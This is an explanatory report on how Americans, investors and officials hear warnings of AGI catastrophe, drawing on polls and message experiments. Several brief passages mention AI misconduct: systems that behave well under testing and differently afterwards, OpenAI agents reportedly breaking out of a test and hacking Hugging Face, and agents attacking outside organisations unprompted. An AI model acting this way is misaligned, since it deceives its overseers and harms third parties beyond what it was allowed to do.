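# How the public, investors and security officials hear warnings of AGI catastrophe

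## The warnings, the audiences and what it means to hear them differently

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Since 2023, many of the researchers and executives trying to build it have publicly warned that it could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently unable to control its own future. Ordinary citizens, investors, national-security officials and legislators all hear these warnings, but they seem to draw different conclusions from them.

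*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 September 2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat from AI to human survival, and that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Nine days later, Serazio (2026) noted in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic were both considering trillion-dollar share offerings, although people inside these companies had issued some of the gravest warnings. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), President Trump had rejected a proposed ban on superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds) on the grounds that America should lead the race. The contrast between these responses is much easier to establish than whether the warnings caused any of them or only coincided with them.

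### A short history of the warnings

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, set out the fear of AGI catastrophe in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Stephen Hawking voiced it regularly, as Philip Ball recalls in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. In 2023 the industry's own leaders took it up. An open letter that March called for a six-month moratorium on developing anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a 22-word sentence in which signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

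More than 350 people initially signed the statement, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, and the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, compared the moment to nuclear scientists' conversations before the atomic bomb existed.

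The organisers were open about whom they wanted to reach. In their launch post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, they said they hoped to widen the range of opinions that people could respectably hold about extinction risk. In *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, Vincent quotes Hendrycks as saying that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". The press release called on governments and the industry to confront the risk, but made no appeal to investors.

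In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that AI will develop drives of its own and will probably pursue ends nobody intended, and that a superintelligence would have a motive and the means to kill everyone. They want to stop the race to build one.

By 2026 the heads of the AI companies had estimated the chance of catastrophe, a figure people in the field call p(doom). *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (Smith, 2026) collects several of these estimates. Altman once put the risk of extinction at about 2% and later called it "big enough to take seriously", while Amodei has repeatedly given a 25% chance that things go very badly, and once 10%. In September a researcher's resignation from Anthropic prompted more warnings, and Amodei proposed that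 the companies slow down together.

These speakers ask for different things. The signatories of the 2023 statement asked for the risk to be made a priority but proposed no specific measure. Yudkowsky and Soares ask for a halt to development, and Amodei asks for a managed pace. People who hear only the 2023 statement have to decide for themselves what policy should follow from it.

### Two claims in one warning

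Anyone who says that AI could end humanity is claiming both that the technology is dangerous and that it will be extremely powerful. AI would have to be extremely powerful to do that, but a listener can accept that it will be powerful without accepting that it is dangerous.

In January 2023, some months before the extinction statement, Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who has long funded work on AI risk, described how this happens in Cold Takes' *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*. Suppose you want a friend to worry about AI. You begin with its power, because he will not care about the danger of something he thinks trivial. But the power is easier to understand than the danger, so he grasps only the power. He concludes that the people or countries he likes should build it first, and sets out to help them. Karnofsky wrote that he had seen something like this in several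 significant instances, but he felt unable to give examples, so his testimony is hard to weigh.

The danger is harder to grasp because the listener has to understand how a system could come to have goals its makers did not intend, and how it might behave well under testing and differently afterwards. To someone who doesn't understand this, "AI is dangerous" sounds like "this is a dangerous weapon", and people usually want a dangerous weapon on their own side. Karnofsky therefore thought that saying only that AI is dangerous carried much the same risk as saying only that it is powerful. He preferred to tell people that AI could turn on whoever builds it. Building AI first is no protection against loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways people can no longer correct.

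### From belief to action

A listener may do four separate things with a warning: believe that AGI is dangerous, believe that it will be powerful, draw a conclusion about policy, and act. Doing one of these does not mean the listener has done the others.

A poll taken within days of the 2023 statement shows that people can agree with a warning about AI without worrying much about how AI will affect their own lives. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,407 American adults about the statement on 2 and 3 June 2023 and adjusted the results to match the population. It estimated that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. Yet 68% worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives, almost the same share as in April, before the statement appeared. Rethink Priorities also cautioned that people who agree with the statement may not support specific policies to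 act on it, and that people may support such policies without ranking AI with pandemics. Agreement therefore shows that a person does not reject the danger, but it is weak evidence of what they would give up to reduce it.

Leaders of the AI laboratories say they believe in both the danger and the power of the technology, yet they keep building it. Smith can think of two reasons why someone would do that: they expect another company to build it if they don't, or they hope that if it doesn't kill them, it will make them immortal. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), adds that for conscientious builders the risk itself justifies building, since somebody worse would otherwise get there first. By this reasoning, a higher estimate of the danger can lead to more building.

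### Danger, opportunity, rivalry

Someone who hears danger in a warning concludes that people should restrain AI. Someone who hears opportunity concludes that AI is worth owning, and someone who hears rivalry concludes that their own country must have it first. Karnofsky made a similar distinction in 2021 in Cold Takes' *How to make the best of the most important century?*, between a "caution" frame, in which the worst outcomes come from haste, and a "competition" frame, in which what matters is who gets there. He says he feels the pull of both, and one listener can hear all three messages. A founder, for example, may fear the technology, raise money to build it and tell a Senate committee that China must not win.

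Each conclusion needs its own evidence. The most telling question about whether the general public hears danger is one that makes people choose between safety and staying ahead. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, in The Straits Times, reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that closed on 20 September 2026. In that poll, 73% thought it more important that the United States develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% that it stay ahead of the rest of the world. The smaller group chose something close to rivalry. Respondents who say only that AI worries them have not heard danger in this sense, because they have not said that anyone should restrain it. Investors hear danger if they sell, refuse to fund a laboratory, or pay for terms that would let someone stop the work.

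An investor has heard opportunity if he pays more for a stake in an AI company after a warning than he would have paid without it. What he would have paid is hard to establish, because AI shares rise for many reasons and a warning often arrives together with an impressive new product. The best evidence of rivalry is an official's own argument. He has heard rivalry if he cites the power or danger of AGI as a reason to outpace China, and danger if he cites it as a reason for limits that would also bind his own country. Support for American technology without reference to what AGI might do counts as neither.

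### Audiences that leave different traces

Researchers learn what the public thinks mainly by asking people questions. They infer investors' views from prices and purchases, and security officials' views from strategies, reports, testimony and speeches. Legislators have ties to all three groups because they need votes, listen to companies and receive security briefings. Researchers can infer their views from bills and hearings.

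These measures differ greatly. A poll counts every respondent equally and asks them to stake no money on their answers, which can change a good deal with the form of the question. When Rethink Priorities offered a scale of words in an earlier survey, an estimated 66% of Americans called human extinction from AI "not at all likely". When it asked for a percentage in June 2023, the median answer was 15% and the most common answer was about 1%. A market price counts people in proportion to their money. It also reflects only the outcomes in which investors expect to be alive to collect, so it is a poor gauge of extinction risk. Many people work on an official document and foreign governments read it, and its writers may leave out what they privately fear.

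The audiences overlap as well. A teacher who tells a pollster that AI frightens her may own shares in chipmakers through her pension fund, and a senator is also a voter. If two groups seem to have heard a warning differently, researchers have to rule out that a single group would look just as divided when its opinions were compared with its investments.

### The warning as a spur

One explanation of the apparent split holds that catastrophe warnings make the public want restraint but make investors and governments hurry. It draws on *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), which catalogues the ways true information can do harm. One of these is the attention hazard, in which drawing attention to a potent idea increases risk even when the idea is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has countless possible methods and does not know which would work best. If defenders constantly talk about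 viral attacks, they show him that viruses are a promising place to look, which shortens his search even though no secret has been revealed. Attempts to suppress an idea often backfire for a similar reason, because the concealment is itself a clue to the idea's value.

Bostrom's listener in that example is an adversary looking for a way to do harm, whereas an investor or defence official who hears a warning about AGI may want only profit or safety. The argument still applies, because a minister with a hundred technologies to consider learns from the warnings which ones experts take most seriously. Karnofsky feared this most from people in and around national security, whose culture he saw as preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries and less interested in dangers that threaten every country.

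Neither man concluded that the warnings should stop. Bostrom allowed that efforts to think about existential risk might do more harm than good, but said that one likes to believe they tend to reduce the risk. Karnofsky considered and rejected the view that raising awareness had already done net harm by drawing investment into AI. He argued that without those efforts, the world might have had more time before dangerous AI arrived, but almost nobody would have been aware of the problem or working on it. Both were judging a history that did not happen, and neither offers a measurement. The order of events does not settle the question either. Serazio points out that the warnings of 2023 came before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, but so did the commercial success of ChatGPT, which would have drawn money even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

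### The suspicion of marketing, and the reply

Critics of the industry suspect that the warnings are meant to attract money, whereas Karnofsky feared that sincere warnings would attract builders by accident. In the week of the 2023 statement, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it "self-serving hype" in an interview with Popular Science. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made the argument more fully in the magazine Undark that year. "Doomsaying is great marketing", he wrote, because a technology able to end human existence must be important, and a firm, agency or school that hears this will fear being left behind. He expected American policymakers to reason that they must not let China get there first. He also thought it cheaper for companies to discuss a hypothetical catastrophe than to fix the bias, errors and job losses their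 products already cause.

The critics are often more generous about motives than their headlines suggest. Calo thought most of the signatories he knew were genuinely concerned. Seymour borrows Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype", for criticism that draws on hype and adds to it, but he does not doubt the good faith of the Anthropic researchers who spoke out in September 2026. Serazio calls the warnings part of the sale, "intentional or not". This form of the suspicion is about what the warnings accomplish, so proof of sincerity does not refute it.

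Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, an online supplement to their book. They mainly argue that an executive's motives have no bearing on how a smarter-than-human machine would behave, so whether talk of danger is profitable doesn't settle whether the danger is real. They add that researchers with no corporate stake, themselves included, gave the same warning years before these companies existed, and say they advised Altman and Elon Musk against founding OpenAI. They also accuse the laboratories of playing the danger down. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but they say that before Congress in 2023 he listed privacy, disinformation and other concerns and left that one out.

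Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, separates three suspicions about why AI companies warn of catastrophe: that they want to hype the product, to distract from present harms, or to have regulators shut out smaller competitors. He answers all three with a 62-page record of a discussion in October 2013, when Amodei, who then had no AI company and no job in technology, debated strategy on the risk from superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. This is good evidence that the fear did not begin as a sales technique, though it could still have a commercial use now.

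Opponents of these critics reply that the warnings hurt the companies' own interests. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that talk of extinction invites pauses and hearings just when the companies must grow quickly to justify their valuations, so as marketing it would be a massive failure. Smith likens the laboratories to a door-to-door salesman who mentions that his microwave has a 2 to 25% chance of destroying the human race. Public opinion in 2026 partly supports him. Futurism's *AI CEOs Baffled by Hatred of Their Technology* reports an Economist/YouGov poll in which 70% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, and a complaint from Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "doomers" had damaged the industry's image. But Futurism also lists pollution, scams and lost jobs among the public's grievances, so the warnings can't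 explain all of the hostility.

Smith's salesman is pitching to a householder, who would use the product. A chatbot's potential users and its maker's potential investors are mostly different people with different things to gain, so a pitch that horrifies the users could still persuade the investors.

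## What opinion polls show about public fear and support for regulation

In many 2026 polls, majorities of Americans said they were uneasy about AI and wanted the government to regulate it. The question closest to the catastrophe warnings came from the Quinnipiac University Poll, which asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Of those surveyed, 73% were concerned (38% "very" and 35% "somewhat"). Quinnipiac also found that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI development, while 9% would not.

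The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, polled adults from 24 to 28 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) adds that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and as many wanted it to protect American workers.

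A Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, taken between 15 and 18 May, found that 77% thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Asked which aim regulation should put first, 80% chose protecting the public interest and 19% chose promoting innovation. The AI Policy Institute, which polls on AI to inform policymakers, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that 56% were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its growth, while 18% were more excited.

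*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a University of Wisconsin report dated June 2026, is based on a survey of 2,519 people in October 2025. Respondents chose from five answers to rate how risky AI would be. For society, 48.6% chose one of the two highest, compared with 34.7% for the average American and 24.1% for themselves.

Not all of this unease is about AGI. The Wisconsin researchers told respondents that AI includes self-driving cars and applications that recommend films, and someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may be worried about jobs. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that jobs were his main worry, though he also mentioned the killer robots in *Terminator*.

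### "Concerned", "likely" and "most likely cause"

People answer questions about extinction very differently depending on the pollster's wording. In April 2023, two months before its survey on the Center for AI Safety's statement, Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 American adults, partly to check a recent YouGov poll. YouGov had asked how concerned people were that AI might end the human race and, separately, how likely they thought it was. Rethink Priorities suspected that "concerned" mixed together how probable people thought extinction was, how bad they thought it would be and how anxious they felt. YouGov had also set no time limit, so respondents could answer "likely" while thinking of the very distant future. Rethink Priorities therefore asked about the next 10 and the next 50 years, then had people pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list.

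| What the pollster asked in spring 2023 | Pollster | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race | YouGov | 46% |
| AI very or somewhat likely to cause extinction, no time limit | YouGov | 44% |
| Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years | Rethink Priorities | 22% |
| Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years | Rethink Priorities | 9% |
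| AI the most likely cause of extinction | Rethink Priorities | 4% |

These answers are compatible. A person who thinks AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone can be very concerned about it and still think nuclear war, which 42% picked from the list, is more likely to end humanity.

Polls in 2026 showed a similar gap. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, far below Quinnipiac's 73%. The September warnings came between the two polls and may explain some of the difference, but Quinnipiac's question was also much easier to say yes to, because respondents only had to be somewhat concerned that a future system could potentially threaten survival. The 73% is therefore the share of people who take the danger seriously,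 and many fewer expect it to happen.

People might also hide what they believe for fear of seeming unhinged or naive. To check, Rethink Priorities asked its respondents to guess how many other Americans thought extinction within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18%, twice the share who called it that likely themselves. The gap could mean that a few people hid their views or that people overestimate how worried others are, and Rethink Priorities could not tell which.

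### What has changed since 2023

The clearest change in the polls is that more Americans expect AI to harm them. In April 2025, 44% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. By March 2026 the figure was 55%, as The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reports. In September it was 53%, which Quinnipiac calls little changed. Between those last two polls, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and the heads of the leading companies called for a slower pace. The rise in pessimism came before these events. Answers to Quinnipiac's question about human survival may have changed more, but there are no earlier results to compare them with.

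Views on the speed of AI were also fairly steady through 2026. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a January Fox News survey in which 59% said AI was moving too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February. YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May, and AP-NORC found 64% in late September. Small differences mean little, because the pollsters worded the question differently and Pew let people say they were not sure, which 16% did. But the polls show no sign of a jump after the September warnings.

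How far opinion has moved since 2023 depends on which poll is the starting point. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 48% of adults expected more good than harm from AI and 31% expected more harm than good. Compared with that estimate, the later pessimism would be a reversal. But Monmouth University's January 2023 poll had found that only 9% expected more good, 41% expected more harm and 46% expected equal amounts. Rethink Priorities offered several possible reasons for the difference. Monmouth had polled earlier, questioned only 805 people and given them fewer gradations to choose from. It had also described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may bring hostile machines to mind.

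It is similarly uncertain how many people supported regulation before the extinction statement of May 2023. Monmouth asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and found 55% in favour and 41% against. Three months later, Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question and found 70% in favour and 21% against. By June 2026, 68% of voters polled by the AI Policy Institute preferred a formal review like the one for new drugs to a less strict approach. If the Rethink Priorities figure is the more accurate baseline, support for drug-style regulation was about as high before the statement as three years after it, and the warnings cannot have created much of the demand.

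Fear of extinction from AI has not risen steadily. YouGov found that 46% of respondents were "concerned" about it in 2023, but only 37% were by March 2025 on a similar question, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

### Regulate, slow down or stop

The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Support was highest when respondents chose between mandatory safety standards for the most advanced models and no regulation, which would leave only users responsible for any illegal activity. It was lowest when they were simply asked whether they supported or opposed federal national-security testing. The 19-point gap can't be attributed to wording alone, because the questions also described different policies. Across the four questions about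 some kind of review or testing before release, support ranged only from 65% to 71%.

Changing the alternative that respondents are offered has a much larger effect. When the institute offered a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, to last until research proved them safe, 63% chose it over no regulation, but only 21% chose the ban over mandatory standards. A question on local data centres isolates the effect because the wording of the ban stayed the same. When the other option was to allow the centres with no AI rules, 57% wanted to keep them out, compared with 38% when the other option was to allow them with safeguards. A campaigner and a lobbyist could therefore both quote the institute's survey truthfully and report very different levels of support for banning more powerful AI.

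The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the moratorium letter of March 2023, surveyed 2,000 adults in the autumn of 2025. It found that 64% favoured an immediate pause on advanced AI until someone could prove it safe. An earlier Rethink Priorities poll told respondents that some technology leaders disagreed with the pause proposed in the 2023 letter, and found 51% in support and 25% opposed. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping until experts could evaluate the safety of powerful systems. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that the public wants to slow AI rather than stop it. On this evidence, most Americans are closer to Amodei's managed pace than to the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want, though many would accept a halt if the only alternative were doing nothing.

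Americans also want the government to regulate AI, but most have little confidence that it can. In a Pew survey summarised in the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact*, 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, and 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop it responsibly. Confidence in federal regulation of AI was already low in 2023, at 39% in Fox News's polling, and was 36% in 2026.

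### Misuse, or AI acting alone

When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. The poll followed a summer in which agents had attacked outside organisations without being told to. Respondents could pick only one answer, so those who chose misuse may also fear loss of control. In June, 84% of voters polled by the AI Policy Institute had agreed that the risk of losing control was serious and that Congress should address it.

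What people conclude depends partly on which of the two dangers they have in mind. Someone who fears misuse can reasonably want their own government to have the technology first, like Karnofsky's listener, but someone who fears loss of control has no such reason to hurry. Many poll questions combine the two dangers. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 78% supported mandatory standards meant to stop people using AI to make bioweapons and to stop AI evading human control, so the result doesn't show which purpose attracted the support.

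The Wisconsin survey suggests one reason why misuse comes first. 41.5% of respondents agreed that generative AI systems, which produce text or images, "can only do what humans tell them to do", while a third disagreed and the rest took no side. For people who believe this, harm from AI has to start with a person. The Future of Life Institute's respondents, who read a short description of superhuman AI before answering, gave some of their highest ratings to human extinction, human enfeeblement and the concentration of power as reasons not to build it. The description may have made them aware of a different danger, but the institute, which campaigns on that danger, wrote it.

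### Competing with China

AP-NORC also asked respondents how important several aims of government AI policy were. About 80% called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, while slightly under half said the same of competing with countries like China. At least a quarter of respondents must therefore have rated both aims that highly.

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a similar level in a late-June survey of 3,488 adults, with 43% calling it extremely or very important that the United States lead the world in AI. Another 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% not too important or not at all important. Only 12% thought the United States was more advanced than China, while 36% thought China was ahead, 18% thought them level and 33% weren't sure. Believing that their country is behind does not seem to be enough to make people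 want to race. Women were more likely than men to think China was ahead (41% to 31%) but less likely to think American leadership highly important (36% to 50%).

Fewer people support an AI race when they have to give something up for it. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage the risks and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026 found almost the same split. Supporters of a race would object that such questions assume a trade-off between care and leadership, and that voters who think America can have both will naturally pick safety.

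Even the 43% probably overstates how many people hear rivalry in the warnings, because Pew didn't ask why American leadership mattered, and some may want it for jobs or national pride. Opinion on working with other countries is less settled. In a Fox News poll, 51% favoured coordinating on AI regulation and 49% favoured acting independently, while 55% of voters polled by the AI Policy Institute supported coordinating standards with allies and 26% opposed it.

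### Party, age and sex

Democrats and Republicans mostly agree about the risks of AI and the need to control it. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. In the Wisconsin survey, the shares of each party who saw a high risk to society differed by less than two percentage points. The parties disagree more about how to deal with other countries. Pew found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought American leadership highly important, and in the Fox News poll six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries while six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone.

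The parties may also be moving apart on the speed of AI development. Around the end of May, YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) gives AP-NORC's figures for late September as 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. By then, Trump had dismissed calls for a slowdown, arguing that China would gain, and some of his supporters may have followed him. However, a comparison between two pollsters is weak evidence of such a shift, and confirming it would require the same pollster to repeat the same question.

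Differences by age are harder to interpret. AP-NORC found that 70% of people under 30 said "too fast", compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over. But Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported that in January the older group had been more worried about speed. On other questions, younger people tend to see more danger, while older people tend to want more control. In 2023 Rethink Priorities found that younger people were more likely to think extinction from AI possible, but the oldest were the most supportive of a pause. In the Wisconsin survey, 57.4% of those aged 18 to 25 saw high risk to society, compared with 44.1% of those 65 and over. In the Fox News poll of May 2026, 84% of older people called regulation urgent, compared with 69% of younger people.

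The AI Policy Institute's figures don't fit this pattern. In its poll, 73% of the oldest voters were more concerned than excited, compared with 41% of the youngest. But the question asked people to weigh concern against excitement, and young voters were twice as likely as the oldest to be excited. Someone who expects both great harm and great benefit might not say they are more concerned than excited.

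Differences between men and women are more consistent. Women were more concerned than men in the AI Policy Institute's survey (65% to 47%), saw more risk in the Wisconsin survey, and in 2023 were less likely to oppose a pause.

These are all polls of Americans. People in China or Europe live under different governments and are in different positions in the race to build AGI, so they could hear the same warnings differently.

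### How far to trust the answers

Two of these pollsters have a stake in the subject. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against the uncontrolled development of powerful AI, and the AI Policy Institute writes for policymakers who are deciding how to regulate it. The AI Policy Institute also surveyed people who had chosen to join web panels, whereas Fox News drew its sample at random from a national voter file. But these two pollsters don't report more support for regulation than the others, which suggests that sponsorship didn't inflate their results. Quinnipiac found 86% support for independent standards, and 80% in the Fox News poll would protect the public before promoting innovation. Both figures are higher than all eight of the AI Policy Institute's oversight figures.

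A poll's sponsor has more influence over how it presents the answers. The Future of Life Institute's headline figure of 64% against developing superhuman AI combines people who would never allow it with people who would allow it once scientists agreed it was safe. For "expert-level" AI, the institute reports the two groups separately. Only 17% would never allow it, while 40% wanted a halt until it was safe.

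Some people will agree with almost any statement a pollster puts to them. This agreement bias may explain why the AI Policy Institute's three agree-or-disagree statements drew 82% to 86%, more than any of its questions about oversight. In one, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. The Future of Life Institute got 64% on much the same matter when it let people choose among several positions. But when the Wisconsin researchers suggested that creating AI was wrong whatever its benefits, 26.5% agreed and 49.5% disagreed. Fox News and AP-NORC also found their majorities with questions that didn't ask people to agree with a statement.

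The harder problem is that many people have thought little about advanced AI. Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that polls on such an unfamiliar subject may collect "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot. In October 2025 fewer than half of the Wisconsin respondents had heard that AI can "hallucinate", or make things up, one of the best-known faults of chatbots. But ignorance does not seem to produce the fear. In the same survey, 48% of people with a college degree saw high risk to society, the same share as among people who had not gone beyond high school. The Future of Life Institute found that respondents who knew more about AI wanted tighter safeguards.

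Answers that people make up on the spot should also change direction when the question changes. Support for a ban does, ranging from a large majority to a small minority depending on the alternative offered. But oversight won by at least five to two in all eight versions of the AI Policy Institute's question, and pollsters with no stake in the matter also found majorities for it.

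## Experiments that test which warnings move people, and in which direction

Opinion polls can show how many people fear AI, but not what frightened them. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that when American voters had to choose, most preferred stricter rules for AI even if China might take the lead. Some of those voters had presumably heard warnings of catastrophe, but comparing them with voters who hadn't would not show what effect the warnings had. People who already distrust technology may pay more attention to such warnings, and the warnings reach them alongside news about lost jobs and data centres.

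In a message experiment, researchers decide at random who reads a warning and who reads something else or nothing. If the groups are large enough, they will otherwise be alike on average, so any difference in their answers too big to be chance must come from the warning. Campaigners and academics also test messages less rigorously, for example by surveying an audience before and after a talk or asking people which of several messages they find most compelling.

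### Headlines, essays and a lecture

The largest experiments on catastrophe warnings tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the three experiments between February and June 2024 and report them in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people through an online panel, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI escaping human control. A second group read about immediate problems such as bias, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

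The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Their ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a point. On a ten-point scale, also used in the third experiment, ratings rose by 0.31. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing so many will produce some effects by chance. After they corrected for this, the ten-point result was no longer statistically significant.

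They found no consistent sign that reading about extinction distracted people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, which just missed significance after the same correction. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been chance. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this evidence concerns individuals. It doesn't show whether talk of extinction diverts funding or regulators' attention, which is much of what the critics fear.

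The experiments show less clearly whether readers came to see AI as dangerous or just as powerful. The "capability" question asked how likely AI was to cause an outcome or be capable of causing it, so a higher answer could mean that a participant had become more afraid or only that they thought AI was more powerful. Hoes and Gilardi recognised that the question mixed several things, and in the later experiments they asked separately about likelihood and impact. The second experiment also asked about AI's power and about support for AI policies, but the main text of their article gives no results for either.

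*AI Persuasion Experiment Results* describes an experiment in which Scott Alexander measured beliefs about both the power and the danger of AI. He asked about three thousand readers of his former blog, Slate Star Codex, to read one essay each, assigned by the last digit of their birth date, which is close to random. Four of the essays argued that AI could be dangerous, and the fifth was a placebo about whether the universe is a simulation.

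Readers' average concern about AI risk rose by half a point on a ten-point scale, and about two-thirds of the increase remained a month later. The four essays on AI had more effect than the placebo, but none had measurably more than the others. Readers also came to think it more likely that a superintelligent AI would turn hostile (the average rating rose from 6.4 to 6.8), that human-level AI would become superintelligent within a year (4.8 to 5.2), and that a hostile superintelligence would defeat humanity (6.8 to 7.1).

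Karnofsky had worried that listeners would grasp AI's power and miss its danger, but these readers seem to have accepted both to about the same degree. They were an unusual group. At least 60% already knew the debate fairly well, and one commenter suggested that some had raised their ratings out of politeness to a writer they liked. The figures for particular beliefs compare averages before and after reading, not readers with the placebo group. A long essay also has room to explain why an AI might turn on its makers, which a headline or a one-sentence statement lacks.

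*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on an evening at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised objections for about 35 minutes, after which the audience asked questions. Of the about 180 people who came, 89 completed matching anonymous surveys before and after the event.

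The surveys asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies went on largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. Nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs, and none raised it. But Alexander had found no clear difference between newcomers and better-informed readers, so it is uncertain whether newcomers are generally easier to persuade.

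The Harvard result is weak evidence about the public. Kestin and Soares had no control group, so they can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effects of answering the same question twice or wanting to agree with a speaker who had just finished talking. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and its average estimate beforehand was about three times the 16% that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023. Before the talk, 93% already agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, so there was little room for agreement to rise. It reached 96%, while strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. The audience arrived worried and left somewhat more worried and more confident in its estimates. Kestin and Soares did not ask what the audience wanted governments to do.

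### Extinction against jobs and children

A warning may frighten people without giving them a reason to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to find which warnings would make Americans sign a petition or contact their representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they showed 1,063 people 15 random sets of four messages each and asked which message in each set was the most compelling and which the least. This method makes people choose between messages, whereas people who rate messages one by one often rate most of them highly.

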